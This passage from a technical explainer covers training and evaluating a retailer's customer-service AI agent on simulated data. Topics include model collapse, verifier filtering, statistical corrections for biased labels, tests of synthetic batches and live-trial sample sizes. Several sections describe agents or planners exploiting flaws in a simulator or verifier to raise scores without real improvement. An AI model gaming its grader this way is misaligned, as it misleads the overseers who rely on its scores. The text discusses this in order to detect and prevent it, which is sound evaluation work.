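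They conclude that stable training needs an outside check. The theory supports this, but the table is less clear, since self-assessment gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. The comparison also favoured self-assessment in one way, because the self-assessment filters kept the best quarter of 20,000 programs, while the compile check accepted programs until it had 5,000. For Qwen2.5-Coder, that took fewer than 5,600 attempts in the last round. On another set of problems, MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did better with no filter than with either of the filters shown for them. The study is good evidence that weak filters don't stop the decline, but poorer evidence about which one to choose.

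### What the copy adds

When a model imitates its own text, everything in the new data comes from the model and from chance, so the data can't contain a fact about the shop that the model lacks. During a rollout in the copy, the shop's real order software can add such facts, for example by rejecting a refund that the agent wrongly thought was allowed.

The verifier also adds information by rejecting refunds of the wrong amount. Even if the agent gets the refund right only one time in five, most of the selected refunds can be correct. This is why the agents that trained on their own verified attempts in cloned websites could improve, while the code models got worse.

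Most of this benefit disappears if the agent's own model also simulates the shop and grades the result, because training is then close to imitation again.

### Corrections from a physics simulator

A simulator can also repair generated examples instead of just accepting or rejecting them. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* with a model that turns descriptions into human movement. They first trained it on real motion data, then trained it further over 50 generations, each time on the same real data plus movements it had just generated.

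Without correction, the final model produced movements that no longer matched their descriptions or obeyed the laws of physics. With correction, a program imitated each generated movement in a physics simulator, so the version used for training was physically possible. The model avoided collapse and produced better movements, even when trained on as many generated examples as real ones. Because every training set also contained all the original data, the experiment doesn't show that the simulator alone could have kept the model stable.

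The researchers also proved a theorem about an ideal correction, which mixes the model's output distribution with that of the best model of its kind:

corrected distribution = (current model + *c* × best model) / (1 + *c*)

Here *c* is the strength of the correction. With *c* = 0 there is no correction, and with *c* = 1 half of the corrected data comes from the best model. In the simplest case, where the best model matches reality exactly, the theorem guarantees stability if the ratio of generated to real data is below (1 + *c*)/(2 + *c*), which is 1/2 without correction and 2/3 with *c* = 1. At a ratio of 0.4, the part of the bound that comes from the starting error shrinks by a third in each generation without correction, and by two thirds with *c* = 1.

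An ideal correction would require sampling from the best possible model, which nobody who still needs to train a model can do, so real corrections only approximate it. For example, a physics simulator can stop a foot from passing through the floor, but it can't check whether the movement fits the description. The theorem's limit also stays below 1 however strong the correction is, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment with equal amounts of real and generated data, and the success of that experiment is an empirical result.

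A correction in the shop would replace the agent's mistake with the right action and keep the rest of the rollout. This would preserve difficult cases that a filter throws away. However, a person or program would have to supply the right action, whereas a filter only has to detect a wrong result.

### Errors the verifier always accepts

Suppose 70% of the agent's rollouts are correct, and the verifier passes 98% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts, it keeps 686 correct ones and 30 wrong ones, so about 4% of the kept data is wrong.

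The effect of errors on later rounds depends on which ones pass the verifier. If each wrong rollout has an independent 10% chance of passing, the next round catches most of the errors that got through the last one. But the verifier may instead always reject nine kinds of error and always accept a tenth, which later rounds with the same verifier won't catch. For example, a verifier that checks only the database will always pass an agent that makes the right refund but tells the customer the wrong date for its arrival.

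The table shows the share of wrong examples, assuming that each new agent exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data and that each kind of error is equally common at the start.

| Rounds of filtering and training | Errors pass at random | The same errors always pass |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 4.4% |
| 12 | almost 0% | 5.2% |

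The two verifiers have the same accuracy on the first batch, so a single test of their error rates would not distinguish them. In the right-hand column, the share of wrong rollouts grows slightly every round because the verifier rejects 2% of correct rollouts and none of these wrong ones. By the eleventh round, the wrong rollouts exceed the 5% that the retailer's standard allows. After the twelfth, the verifier still passes about 98% of the agent's work.

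Real training doesn't reproduce proportions exactly. Reinforcement learning also uses failed rollouts, but it doesn't remove these errors either, because a wrong rollout that always passes the verifier earns the same reward as a correct one. More rounds and rollouts won't help. Someone has to find the error outside the training loop, for instance by reading conversations or following up with customers, and then change the verifier.

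### How filtering narrows the data

Even a perfectly accurate verifier can reduce variety, because it keeps more examples of what the agent already does well. Suppose 90% of tasks are routine and the agent solves 95% of them, while 10% are difficult and it solves 20%. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 855 routine and 20 difficult ones pass, so difficult tasks make up 2.3% of the training examples. The maintainers can restore the balance by generating more attempts at those tasks, but the 20 successes may all use the same approach, and copying them adds no variety.

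Filtering can also remove valid methods. Suppose half of the agent's correct solutions refund the card and half send a replacement, and the customer is equally happy with either. The verifier passes 98% of the refunds but only 90% of the replacements, because it sometimes runs before the warehouse has recorded the dispatch. After 12 rounds, replacements make up about 26% of the data, and after 24 rounds about 11%. Song and colleagues show that a loop without real data can settle only on whichever available outputs are most likely to pass.

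The narrowing can be useful or harmless. The retailer wants wrong refunds to disappear, and it may not care if the agent uses fewer greetings. The narrowing becomes a problem when a customer needs a method the agent no longer uses, such as sending a replacement for a gift that must arrive by Friday.

### Loops that people curate

People can do the filtering by choosing the outputs they prefer, which researchers call curation. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, describe a 2024 result by Ferbach and colleagues that a single model trained repeatedly on curated outputs can converge to the outputs with the highest expected reward, meaning those that people like best. Noisy or malicious choices can disrupt this convergence.

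Even when it works, curation can eliminate what a minority wants. Suppose the agent writes short replies half of the time and detailed ones half of the time. Reviewers see two random replies to each message and choose one for training. When the two differ, they prefer the short reply 70% of the time. If *p* is the current share of short replies, the next share is

*p* + 0.4*p*(1 − *p*)

The share of less detailed replies rises from 50% to 60% after one round, 70% after two, and 90% after five. After twelve rounds of voting on each pair, it is 99.7%, even though reviewers had only a moderate preference and chose the detailed reply in 30% of the mixed pairs.

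Zhang and colleagues studied two models that train on each other's outputs, as an image generator and a captioning model might. With enough real data in every round, the pair settles into a stable state. But increasing the curation of one model can make either model fit people's preferences less well in the long run. They found this effect in theory and confirmed it in experiments.

The retailer could create such a pair by retraining its simulated customers on the agent's conversations. Suppose reviewers select the shortest successful ones. In these, the customer usually gave the order number at once, so the next simulated customer does this more often. The agent then gets less practice asking for the number, even though every selected conversation was a good one.

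*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to larger networks. Training on one another's outputs tends to make the models more alike. Stability depends on the cycles in the network, because a disturbance in one model can travel through the others and return. Each model along the way makes the disturbance larger or smaller by some factor. If the product of these factors around any cycle reaches 1, the guarantee of stability no longer holds.

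The experiments testing the theory used simple clusters of points and small images, so applying it to service agents is an inference. A copy in which the agent, the simulated customer and the grader all retrain on the same conversations contains several such cycles. A model that isn't retrained doesn't pass a disturbance on, so if the maintainers retrain only the agent, the only cycle left is the one in which the agent learns from its own outputs.

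## Training methods that allow for a faulty copy

Calibration reduces the errors in a copy, but some always remain, because the copy is simpler than the shop and the records don't cover everything. Engineers can allow for these errors by training the agent in many versions of the copy instead of one, correcting the training signal with a few trusted real cases, or limiting how much the generated data counts. They can also test whether a batch of generated data improves the agent before they rely on it.

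### Many versions of the shop

Suppose the retailer has hired a new courier and doesn't yet know how long deliveries will take. If every parcel in the copy takes four days, the agent can learn to tell customers "four days" without looking anything up. Domain randomisation, a method from robotics, avoids this by drawing a new delivery time for each rollout, say from two to eight days. No fixed answer is right in every rollout, so the agent does best by checking the tracking page. If it has nothing to check, it learns the action that works best on average.

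The engineers have to choose the ranges. A narrow range may exclude the true value, while a very wide one trains the agent for shops that could not exist. For example, if half of all parcels are lost in some versions, the agent may learn to send a replacement whenever a parcel is a day late.

Bayesian training chooses versions of the simulated copy more carefully, by weighting them according to how well they fit the real data. Each version starts with a weight called its prior probability. The engineers multiply this weight by the probability of the real observations under that version, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. They then draw versions for training in proportion to the new weights.

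For example, suppose three versions of the copy start with equal weights, and 20%, 50% and 80% of late parcels turn up within two days in them. The retailer follows four late parcels, and three turn up in that time. The probability of this result is 2.6%, 25% and 41% in the three versions, so their new weights are 4%, 36% and 60%. Averaged over the versions with these weights, 67% of late parcels turn up. If sending a replacement at once would resolve 75% of these cases, an agent trained across the versions learns to send one. An agent trained only in the version that best fits the four parcels, where 80% turn up, learns to tell customers to wait.

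*A Bayesian Framework for Digital Twin-Based Control, Monitoring, and Data Collection* (Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi, 2022) tested the method on four devices that send data to one base station over a shared channel. A device that transmitted alone always succeeded. When two transmitted together, one packet arrived 80% of the time and both arrived 20% of the time. When three or four transmitted together, no packets arrived. The devices could not communicate with each other, so each had to learn when to transmit.

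The digital twin used at most 20 time steps of random transmissions to estimate how the channel behaved and how often the devices had something to send. The devices then trained in the twin by reinforcement learning. With 10 steps of real data, training across versions of the twin gave 20% more successful packets per time step than training in the most probable version alone. With more data the advantage disappeared, and both methods did about as well as training in the true system. The retailer would therefore gain most from training across versions in the first weeks with a new courier.

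The experiment suited the method well. The "true system" was itself a simulation. Only the probabilities were unknown, because the twin already had the right structure, including how the devices stored packets and which ones produced related data.

Disagreement between the versions can also show which real data to collect next. In another experiment, the devices chose transmissions whose results the versions predicted differently. After two rounds of five steps each, this gave 18.5% higher throughput than collecting data at random.

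The same idea could help with the coffee-machine repairs that the retailer's agent never offers. The records contain no repairs, so they can't change the relative weights of versions that differ only in how often repairs succeed. If the prior spreads that success rate evenly from 0% to 100%, the average is 50%, which is higher than the 40% for refunds. The agent would then start offering repairs, and the shop would record the results. But if the prior puts nearly all its weight close to the maintainer's guess of 20%, the agent would still never offer a repair.

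### When no version contains the true system

Now suppose that 65% of late parcels really turn up, but the copy still has only the 20%, 50% and 80% versions. After 400 late parcels, of which 260 turn up, the 50% version outweighs the 80% version by more than 400 to 1, and more records would only increase the weight of this wrong version. Nearly all training then takes place in a simulated shop where half of late parcels turn up. If replacements resolve 60% of cases, the agent learns to send them, although waiting would resolve 65% in the live shop.

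Adding versions with rates in between would fix the problem in this example, but it would not help if every version lacked the same part of the shop, such as the second warehouse in the earlier example.

Ruah and colleagues note that the benefits of Bayesian training depend on a reasonable prior and model of the environment, although some methods make it more robust to a wrong model. Training across many versions takes more computation, but its results are easier to reuse because one set of weighted versions can train several different models. A correction to the training loss can compensate for errors that all the versions share, but it has to be worked out separately for each task.

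### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the agent includes a model that decides whether a return request qualifies for a refund. The copy can label all 10,000 of the shop's past requests, but it still applies the old 30-day limit instead of the new 14-day one. People have checked another 100 requests against the current policy.

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses the checked requests to measure how far the copy's labels distort the training loss:

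corrected loss = (1/*N*) Σ *ℓ*(*x̃ⱼ*, *f*(*x̃ⱼ*)) + (1/*n*) Σ [*ℓ*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *ℓ*(*xᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*))]

Here *ℓ* is the model's loss on one case, and *f*(*x*) is the copy's label for input *x*. The first sum covers the *N* requests that only the copy has labelled. The second covers the *n* checked requests, each with a true label *yᵢ*. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and that model A has learned the copy's old rule while model B has mostly learned the new one.

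| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss with the copy's labels, 10,000 requests | 4% | 9% |
| Loss with the true labels, 100 requests | 11% | 6% |
| Loss with the copy's labels, same 100 requests | 5% | 10% |
| Corrected loss | 4 + 11 − 5 = 10% | 9 + 6 − 10 = 5% |

Judged by the copy's labels alone, model A looks better. The correction reverses the order.

The copy's labels enter the formula twice, with opposite signs. If both groups of requests come from the same population, the two terms cancel on average and leave only the loss with the true labels, so the copy's labels add no bias, however bad they are.

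Bad labels do make the result less precise. Suppose the retailer wants to estimate the average delivery time, which varies between orders with a standard deviation of 2 days. The average of 50 true times has a standard error of 0.28 days. The copy also predicts a time for these 50 orders and for 10,000 others. If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 days, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.07 days, about the same as the average of 740 true times. If its errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 days, the standard error rises to 0.35 days, and the retailer would do better to ignore the copy. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that, in general, the losses with the copy's labels must be sufficiently correlated with the losses with the true labels for the copy to improve precision.

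A tuned version handles this by multiplying both terms that contain the copy's labels by a number *λ* between 0 and 1. At *λ* = 0 training uses only the real cases, and at *λ* = 1 it uses the full formula. The bias cancels at any value of *λ*. In *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) adjust *λ* during training to keep the noise in the updates low, so nobody has to know in advance how good the labels are.

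They tested this on estimating people's ages from photographs, using about 700 photographs labelled with true ages and 16,500 labelled by another model. When that model's training data included few people under 30, pooling its labels with the true ones gave worse results than using the 700 true ages alone. The tuned correction gave better results than either method.

### Making the real cases go further

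The basic method needs real cases that nobody has used to build or calibrate the copy, since otherwise the copy's errors on them will look too small. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2024) shows that setting these cases aside can cancel the method's benefit. Sifaou and Simeone estimated a phone's position inside a building from Wi-Fi signal strengths, using half of the labelled measurements to train the labelling model and half for the correction. The result was worse than using all the labelled data directly, even with a tuned *λ*.

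A cross-validated version avoids the split by dividing the real cases into several parts. For each part, it trains a labelling model on the other parts and measures that model's errors on the part left out, so every case is used for both training and measuring errors. This version clearly beat training on the labelled data alone. It also did well at choosing the direction of a radio beam from a device's location, with 300 or 3,000 of 38,038 locations labelled, a task where pooling true and predicted labels gave no gain. Adding a tuned *λ* to the cross-validated version gave the best results, with the largest gains when labels were scarcest. The retailer's maintainers could similarly calibrate the copy five times, leaving out a different fifth of the checked cases each time.

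A single correction can also fail when the copy is accurate for some cases and wrong for others. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied another beam-direction task, in which the copy's labels did not account for buildings. These labels were exactly right where a device could see the base station and often badly wrong where it could not. With 150 true labels among 30,000 locations, both pooling and the basic correction did worse than training on the true labels alone. A single tuned weight fell to zero, which discarded the good labels along with the bad ones. With a separate weight for each type of location, the model did as well as the basic correction where the copy's labels were right, and as well as a model trained on real data where they were wrong.

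The retailer could use one weight for delivery questions and another for refund disputes if it has enough checked cases of each. But a random sample of a hundred checked cases would include only about one customs case.

### From labels to rollouts

All these corrections assume that the inputs the copy labels come from the same population as the real cases. Shoham and colleagues call this assumption a key limitation and warn that generated inputs can break it. In the refund example, customers wrote all the requests and the copy supplied only the labels. When the copy also simulates the customers, the two terms that use its labels no longer cancel.

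Weighting cases differently during training can correct a known difference in how often each type occurs. Suppose delivery questions make up 70% of cases in the copy but 40% in the real shop, and the rest are disputes. Each simulated delivery question should then count 4/7 as much, and each simulated dispute twice as much. Weighting by case type doesn't correct for simulated customers who write more clearly than real ones.

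*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning. A trusted source and a cheaper one both grade the same attempts at a few tasks, and the cheaper one alone grades attempts at many others. The retailer could have both people and its usual verifier grade the rollouts for 200 tasks, and use only the verifier for the rest. If the verifier always passes replies that give the wrong date for a refund, people would fail those replies, and the correction would reduce the incentive to write them. This addresses errors that repeated filtering with the same verifier never removes. It can't fix errors in the copy's own responses, because both graders see the same simulated rollout.

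### How much generated data to use

The simplest way to combine real and generated data is to pool them and treat every example alike. The ratio then depends on how much data the copy produces. With 50 real cases and 10,000 generated ones, the real cases make up about 0.5% of the training set.

Whether the extra data helps depends on its bias. Suppose the retailer again has 50 real delivery times with a standard deviation of 2 days. The generated times have the same standard deviation but are 0.3 days too short on average. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated average.

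| Generated cases | Every case counts equally | Best weights for this bias |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 40 | 0.062 | 0.056 |
| 500 | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.042 |

Forty generated cases help because they reduce random error more than they add bias. With 500 generated cases, the estimate is slightly worse than with none. In this example, pooling any number of generated cases with the real ones does no harm if the bias is 0.2 days or less. With 500 real cases instead of 50, that limit falls to about 0.06 days, so a copy that helps a retailer with little data can harm one with more.

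The best weights follow from a formula that Frankel and colleagues derive for one training step, when generated labels are plentiful:

*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

Here *B* is the bias of the generated labels, *n* is the number of real cases, and *S* is the variance in the real data that the generated labels don't explain. The number *a* is the share of the bias that the method removes. Full prediction-powered correction has *a* = 1, and training on generated labels alone has *a* = 0. In the delivery example, where generated and real times are unrelated apart from their averages, *a* is the weight on the real data, which is 53% with 50 real cases and 92% with 500.

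Accepting some bias can be worthwhile because removing all of it limits how precise an update can be. Frankel and colleagues prove that the variance of a fully corrected update can't fall below *S*/*n*, however many generated labels the engineers add. Past a certain point, only more real cases can make the update more precise.

But nobody knows the bias exactly. An estimate from fifty deliveries would have a standard error of 0.28 days, so the retailer could easily mistake a bias of 0.3 days for none. Frankel and colleagues estimate the balance during training and adjust it at each step. In one test, their method ended up relying almost entirely on generated labels when these were accurate, and kept part of the correction when they were biased. They report that it beat earlier methods for combining scarce human feedback with generated labels, in experiments that included a three-billion-parameter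 language model.

The formula minimises the error of a single update. It leaves out the harm done if next month's agent inherits the bias and passes it on, so a retailer that retrains every month has reason to give real data more weight than the formula does. Keeping the original real data also limits collapse over many generations.

A retailer can also choose the ratio by experiment, training several agents on different mixtures and comparing them on real cases. The best agent's score will tend to be too high because the agent was chosen for that score, so the retailer needs a second set of cases to measure its performance.

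### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Before choosing a ratio, the retailer may want to know whether a particular batch of generated data helps at all. Tao, Xu and colleagues (2026) test this in *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* by training one model with the batch and one without it, then comparing their losses on real cases. For each case, *d* is the loss without the batch minus the loss with it, so a positive *d* means the batch helped on that case.

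In the direct test, an imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new case that the batch will help. If losses lie between 0 and 1, each case multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + *sd*, where *s* is the stake, chosen before the result is known. With a stake of 0.5, wealth grows by half when only the model trained with the batch gets a case right, and halves when only the other model does. It stays the same when both models are right or both are wrong.

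If the batch doesn't help on average, these bets can't be expected to make money. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the bettor's wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The retailer can therefore accept the batch as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of accepting a useless one. It can check after every case and continue as long as it likes. With an ordinary test designed for 200 cases, adding more cases after looking at the result would invalidate the error rate.

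If the batch fixes 6% of cases and spoils 2%, the agent's success rate rises by 4 percentage points. With a stake of 0.5, the bettor's wealth then reaches 20 after about 290 cases on average. If the batch fixes 4% and spoils 3%, the best fixed stake is about 0.14, and the test takes about 4,200 cases. If the cases run out before the wealth reaches 20, the evidence is too weak to accept the batch, but this doesn't show that the batch is harmful.

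Comparing two agents is harder in a live shop because each customer can deal with only one of them. For a narrow decision such as refund eligibility, both models can judge the same recorded request. For whole conversations, the retailer would have to assign customers to the agents at random and compare the outcomes in pairs. If the agents succeed 95% and 91% of the time, this takes about 480 pairs, or nearly 1,000 customers.

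### A faster test with a doubtful assumption

Tao and colleagues' preferred test needs fewer real cases in most of their experiments. It assumes that if a batch is useless, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so randomly reversing its sign changes nothing important. The test repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random and recalculates their average. The bettor's wealth grows if the flipped averages rarely match the real one. The test takes real cases in batches, abandons a batch when the results look unpromising, and carries the wealth over to fresh cases.

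This symmetry-based test also assumes that generated data can't make the model worse on average. That is hard to accept in a loop where generated data may be making the model worse at rare cases. Suppose a batch reduces loss by 0.01 on 98% of cases but raises it by 1 on the 2% that concern unusual refunds, so that it does harm on average. A sample of 50 real cases has a 36% chance of containing no unusual refund, and every difference in such a sample favours the batch. Random sign flips would almost never give such a favourable result, so a basic sign-flip test would accept the batch. In the direct test, each small gain would increase the bettor's wealth by only 0.5% at a stake of 0.5. Wealth would reach 20 only after about 600 such cases in a row, and an unusual refund would almost certainly appear before then.

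Tao and colleagues compared the tests in three experiments. They allowed a 10% error rate, so the bettor's wealth only had to reach 10. In the first experiment, they trained a simple classifier on 100 real and 50 generated examples. In the second, they trained a scheduler for network traffic on 10 real episodes and 30 from a digital twin, whose arrival rates and deadlines were wrong by up to half. In the third, they trained a neural network to predict maps of radio signal strength from 64 detailed maps and 192 cruder ones, with 196 levels of crudeness.

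| Task | Batches that helped | Found by the symmetry-based test | Found by the direct test |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Classification | 573 of 1,000 | Over half, using 500 real cases on average | Over half, but only after more than 1,000 |
| Traffic scheduling | 99 of 200 | 66% after 16 episodes, 78% using 88 on average | Almost none after 16, 72% using 144 on average |
| Radio maps | 123 of 196 | 46% after 50 maps, 51% using 227 on average | None after 50, 3% after 400 |

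The generated data failed to help in 37% to 51% of the trials, depending on the task. This shows that adding generated data is not automatically safe, but it doesn't predict how often a working copy would fail, because the engineers deliberately varied the data's quality in the last two tasks.

The symmetry-based test wrongly accepted fewer than 10% of the unhelpful batches in every experiment, although its assumption that generated data can't do harm was often false. The rate came close to that limit only for the radio maps, at 9.6%. This is reassuring, but the experiments did not test a batch that improves performance on common cases and ruins it on rare ones, and all the "real" data came from simulations or formulas.

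The direct test did poorly on radio maps partly because of how loss was measured. When Tao and colleagues instead scored how well each predicted map showed the area with a strong signal, 93 of the 196 batches helped. After 40 maps on average, the direct test found 95.7% of the helpful batches and the symmetry-based test found 92.5%. The new loss always lay between 0 and 1 and produced fewer extreme differences, which suits the direct test.

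The retailer's loss is also limited to this range, because the agent either resolves a case or doesn't. The retailer can therefore use the direct test and avoid the doubtful assumption. But the 5% error rate applies to only one batch. If the retailer tested a useless batch every month, the chance of accepting at least one within a year could be as high as 46%. Requiring a wealth of 240 instead of 20 would keep the risk for the whole year below 5%. In the example where the batch fixes 6% of cases and spoils 2%, each test would then take about 520 real cases instead of 290.

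## Evidence that the standard is being met

Suppose the retailer's agent scored 94% in the copy in January and 98% in June. It may be resolving more real cases, but it may also have learned to exploit errors in the copy, or the maintainers may have added easier tasks. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the agent was trained on data from the same copy used to test it. New tasks from that copy would contain the same errors.

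A rising score in simulation is still some evidence of real improvement. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested robots on real hardware at intermediate stages of their reinforcement learning in a simulator. Real success generally rose with simulated success, although the match was imperfect.

Optimising a model for a score makes the score less informative. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested five driving planners, programs that choose a car's path, before and after optimising them for a simulated driving score. They ran each planner in one version of a simulator where a simulated controller steered the car along the planned path as closely as a car can follow it, and in another where the car moved exactly as planned. After optimisation, all five planners scored higher with the controller, but three scored lower without it. One of the three, Qwen-Drive, rose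 from 0.70 to 0.83 with the controller and fell from 0.79 to 0.40 without it. The gains therefore depended on a detail of the simulator, though the experiment can't show which result to believe because neither version is a real road.

The main score in that study also gave no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. In 42 matched pairs of paths, the wrong-way path ran against the traffic for 8.8 metres on average and scored almost exactly the same as the correct one. Two of the planners scored higher after reinforcement learning but kept to the correct direction less often. A verifier that checks refunds but not what the agent told the customer has the same weakness.

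Better evidence has to come from outside the training loop. New live records are partly independent of the loop, and an anchor set of independently checked cases is more so. The next steps are to run the new agent silently alongside the current one, and then to compare the two in a randomised trial with real customers.

### Replaying new live records

To test a new version of the agent, engineers can show it cases that arrived after the last calibration, stopping each at a decision, and compare its choice with what happened. They can also replay the recorded actions in the copy to check whether it responds as the shop did.

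*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) used replay to check a driving simulator. Recorded human driving completed all 90 test events in the simulator, so the simulator was not causing failures. The planner also made the same go-or-stop decision on the original and redrawn versions of 99.0% of the images. The retailer could replay refunds that human colleagues correctly granted, and any that the copy rejects would point to an error in the copy. The retailer should also replay requests that were correctly refused, because granted refunds can't show that the copy is too lenient.

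Replay is much less informative once the new agent departs from the record. If the old agent asked for a photo and the new one asks for an order number, the customer's next recorded message still contains a photo. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published replay scores with scores from simulated drives in which the car's actions change what happens next. Across seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path did not correlate significantly with the score from the simulated drives.

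A replay score that included collisions and progress tracked the driving score much better across eight planners, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Even so, the planner SafeDrive ranked third in replay but fifth in the simulated drives, where it lost points because its caution made it slow. Similarly, a service agent that asks for one more confirmation at every step could look good in replay but exhaust real customers.

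Replay also can't show whether customers would have accepted the coffee-machine repair that no agent offered.

### The anchor set

An anchor set is a set of real cases with trusted outcomes, kept out of training and calibration. Each month the retailer could draw 820 of its 10,000 cases at random, before the maintainers see the records, and have experienced staff work out how each case should have ended. The staff check the order, payment and policy, and read what the agent told the customer. Their answers don't depend on the copy or the verifier. The staff can then judge how the deployed agent did, and engineers can test a new version on the decisions in the same cases.

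Small reviewing errors can change whether an agent appears to meet a 95% standard. Suppose the reviewers fail 2% of correctly resolved cases and pass 10% of the others. An agent that resolves exactly 95% would then appear to resolve 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 10 = 93.6%. Having two people judge some of the cases independently would show how often reviewers disagree, but not mistakes that both reviewers make.

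The set also misses customers who go to their bank instead of writing to the shop, so the retailer needs to count bank disputes separately.

An anchor set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose engineers test ten versions on the same 820 cases. Each version would resolve 94% of live cases, and the versions make their mistakes independently of one another. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the best of the ten will score about 95.3% on average and appear to meet the standard. The effect is smaller if the versions tend to fail on the same cases.

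The test set can also stop being independent even if nobody trains on it. If an engineer reads the failures and adjusts the simulated copy to prevent them, those cases become calibration data. The set's answers may also go out of date when a policy changes.

The retailer can limit overuse of the test set by choosing between versions on one part and testing only the chosen version on a part held back for that purpose. It has enough traffic to draw new cases every month and can then give the old ones to the maintainers. Keeping a few hundred cases longer would let engineers compare versions from different months, provided someone rechecks the answers after each policy change.

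### Silent running

In silent running, the new agent receives live cases at the same time as the existing agent, but the shop doesn't send the new agent's replies or carry out its actions. This tests the new agent on current customers, prices and stock, including changes that nobody has added to the copy. It can also expose technical faults, such as commands in the wrong format.

The customer is replying to the current agent, not the new one. If the two agents choose the same action at 90% of steps, only 43% of eight-step conversations stay on the same path (0.9⁸). Once they diverge, reviewers can judge the new agent's next action, but not how the case would have ended under it.

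Reviewers can save time by reading only the points where the agents disagree, but they would miss mistakes that both agents make. Shared mistakes are likely when the new version started from the old one. Reviewers would catch some of them by also reading a random sample of the points where the agents agree.

### Randomised comparison on live traffic

Only a live trial shows how customers respond to the new agent. The shop assigns customers at random to the current version or the new one and compares the results, as Cursor did with its coding model. Because the assignment is random, a slow courier or a December rush affects both groups alike.

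*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes live trials of support agents that the Brazilian bank Nubank had first screened with simulated customers. In the first trial, a new card-support agent replaced a narrower one. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 4.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 5.7). A score based on whether customers would recommend the service rose by 36.7 points.

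In the second trial, the bank switched the agent to an open-weight model, and the share of sessions with no request for a person rose by another 8.8 points. The recommendation score changed by −1.2 points, with an interval from −4.0 to 1.6, so the trial found no clear loss of satisfaction but could not rule out a fall of almost 4 points.

Neither measure shows that the agent was right, because a customer who believes a false promise of a refund also leaves without asking to speak to a person. The retailer would have to check a sample of cases from each group. It also needs each version's success rate, since one version can beat another while both fall short of 95%.

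Random assignment doesn't remove effects that pass between the groups. If the new agent gives away the last replacement kettles, the current agent can't offer them, and its results suffer. A short trial also misses slow changes, such as customers learning to expect vouchers.

### How many cases the retailer needs

To detect a fall in the agent's success rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the retailer needs about

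*n* = [(1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

checked cases. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rate is *p*₀. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of an alarm when the true rate is *p*₁. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the calculation is (0.359 + 0.215) / 0.02 = 28.7, and its square is about 820.

| Success rate falls from 95% to | Checked cases needed |
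|---:|---:|
| 90% | 150 |
| 92% | 380 |
| 93% | 820 |
| 94% | 3,100 |

An agent that passes exactly 95% of cases would fail 41 of 820 on average, and one that passes 93% would fail about 57. The retailer should raise the alarm at 52 failures.

To show that the agent meets the standard, the retailer has to reverse the test and check whether the results would be unlikely from an agent at 95% or below. The absence of an alarm isn't enough, because an agent at 93% goes undetected one time in five. An agent that really resolves 97% of cases has an 80% chance of passing the reversed test with about 630 cases. An agent at 96% needs about 2,700 for the same chance, and one at exactly 95% will almost never pass, so a retailer that wants regular proof of 95% has to aim for a higher rate.

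Comparing two versions takes more cases than measuring one because both rates are uncertain. Telling a 95% rate from a 93% rate takes about 1,740 cases per version. If the retailer sends only 5% of its traffic to a new version to be safe, that version gets 500 cases a month. Serious harm would show up quickly, but a two-point difference would take more than three months to detect.

### Rare groups and late outcomes

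If the agent's success rate on the roughly 100 customs cases a month falls from 95% to 80%, the overall rate falls by only 0.15 percentage points. A random sample of 820 cases would include about eight customs cases, too few to detect the drop reliably.

The retailer can instead choose 27 customs cases at random and raise the alarm if four or more fail. This gives an 82% chance of detecting the fall to 80%, with a 4% chance of a false alarm. The retailer has to give these extra cases less weight when it calculates the overall rate. Detecting a fall to 93% on customs cases would still take 820 cases, more than eight months of customs traffic.

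Monitoring many groups makes false alarms more likely. With 20 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64% every month. Limiting the chance to 0.25% per group would reduce the overall chance to about 5%, but each group would then need more cases to detect a real decline.

Some failures are discovered late. If half of all failures appear only when the customer reads a bank statement 30 days later, an agent that actually resolves 93% of cases will seem to have resolved 96.5% of this week's. New versions will also look better than old ones because customers have had less time to complain, so the retailer should compare versions using cases of the same age.

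Waiting for late outcomes delays the alarm. If the staff check 40 cases a day and judge each one after 30 days, they need about 50 days to collect 820 judgments on a new version. The shop handles almost 17,000 cases in that time, so a fall in the success rate from 95% to 93% would cause about 330 extra failures. The monthly retraining would also have replaced the agent at least once by then. Reviewers can shorten the wait by checking directly whether a payment left the shop's account.

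### Checking after every case

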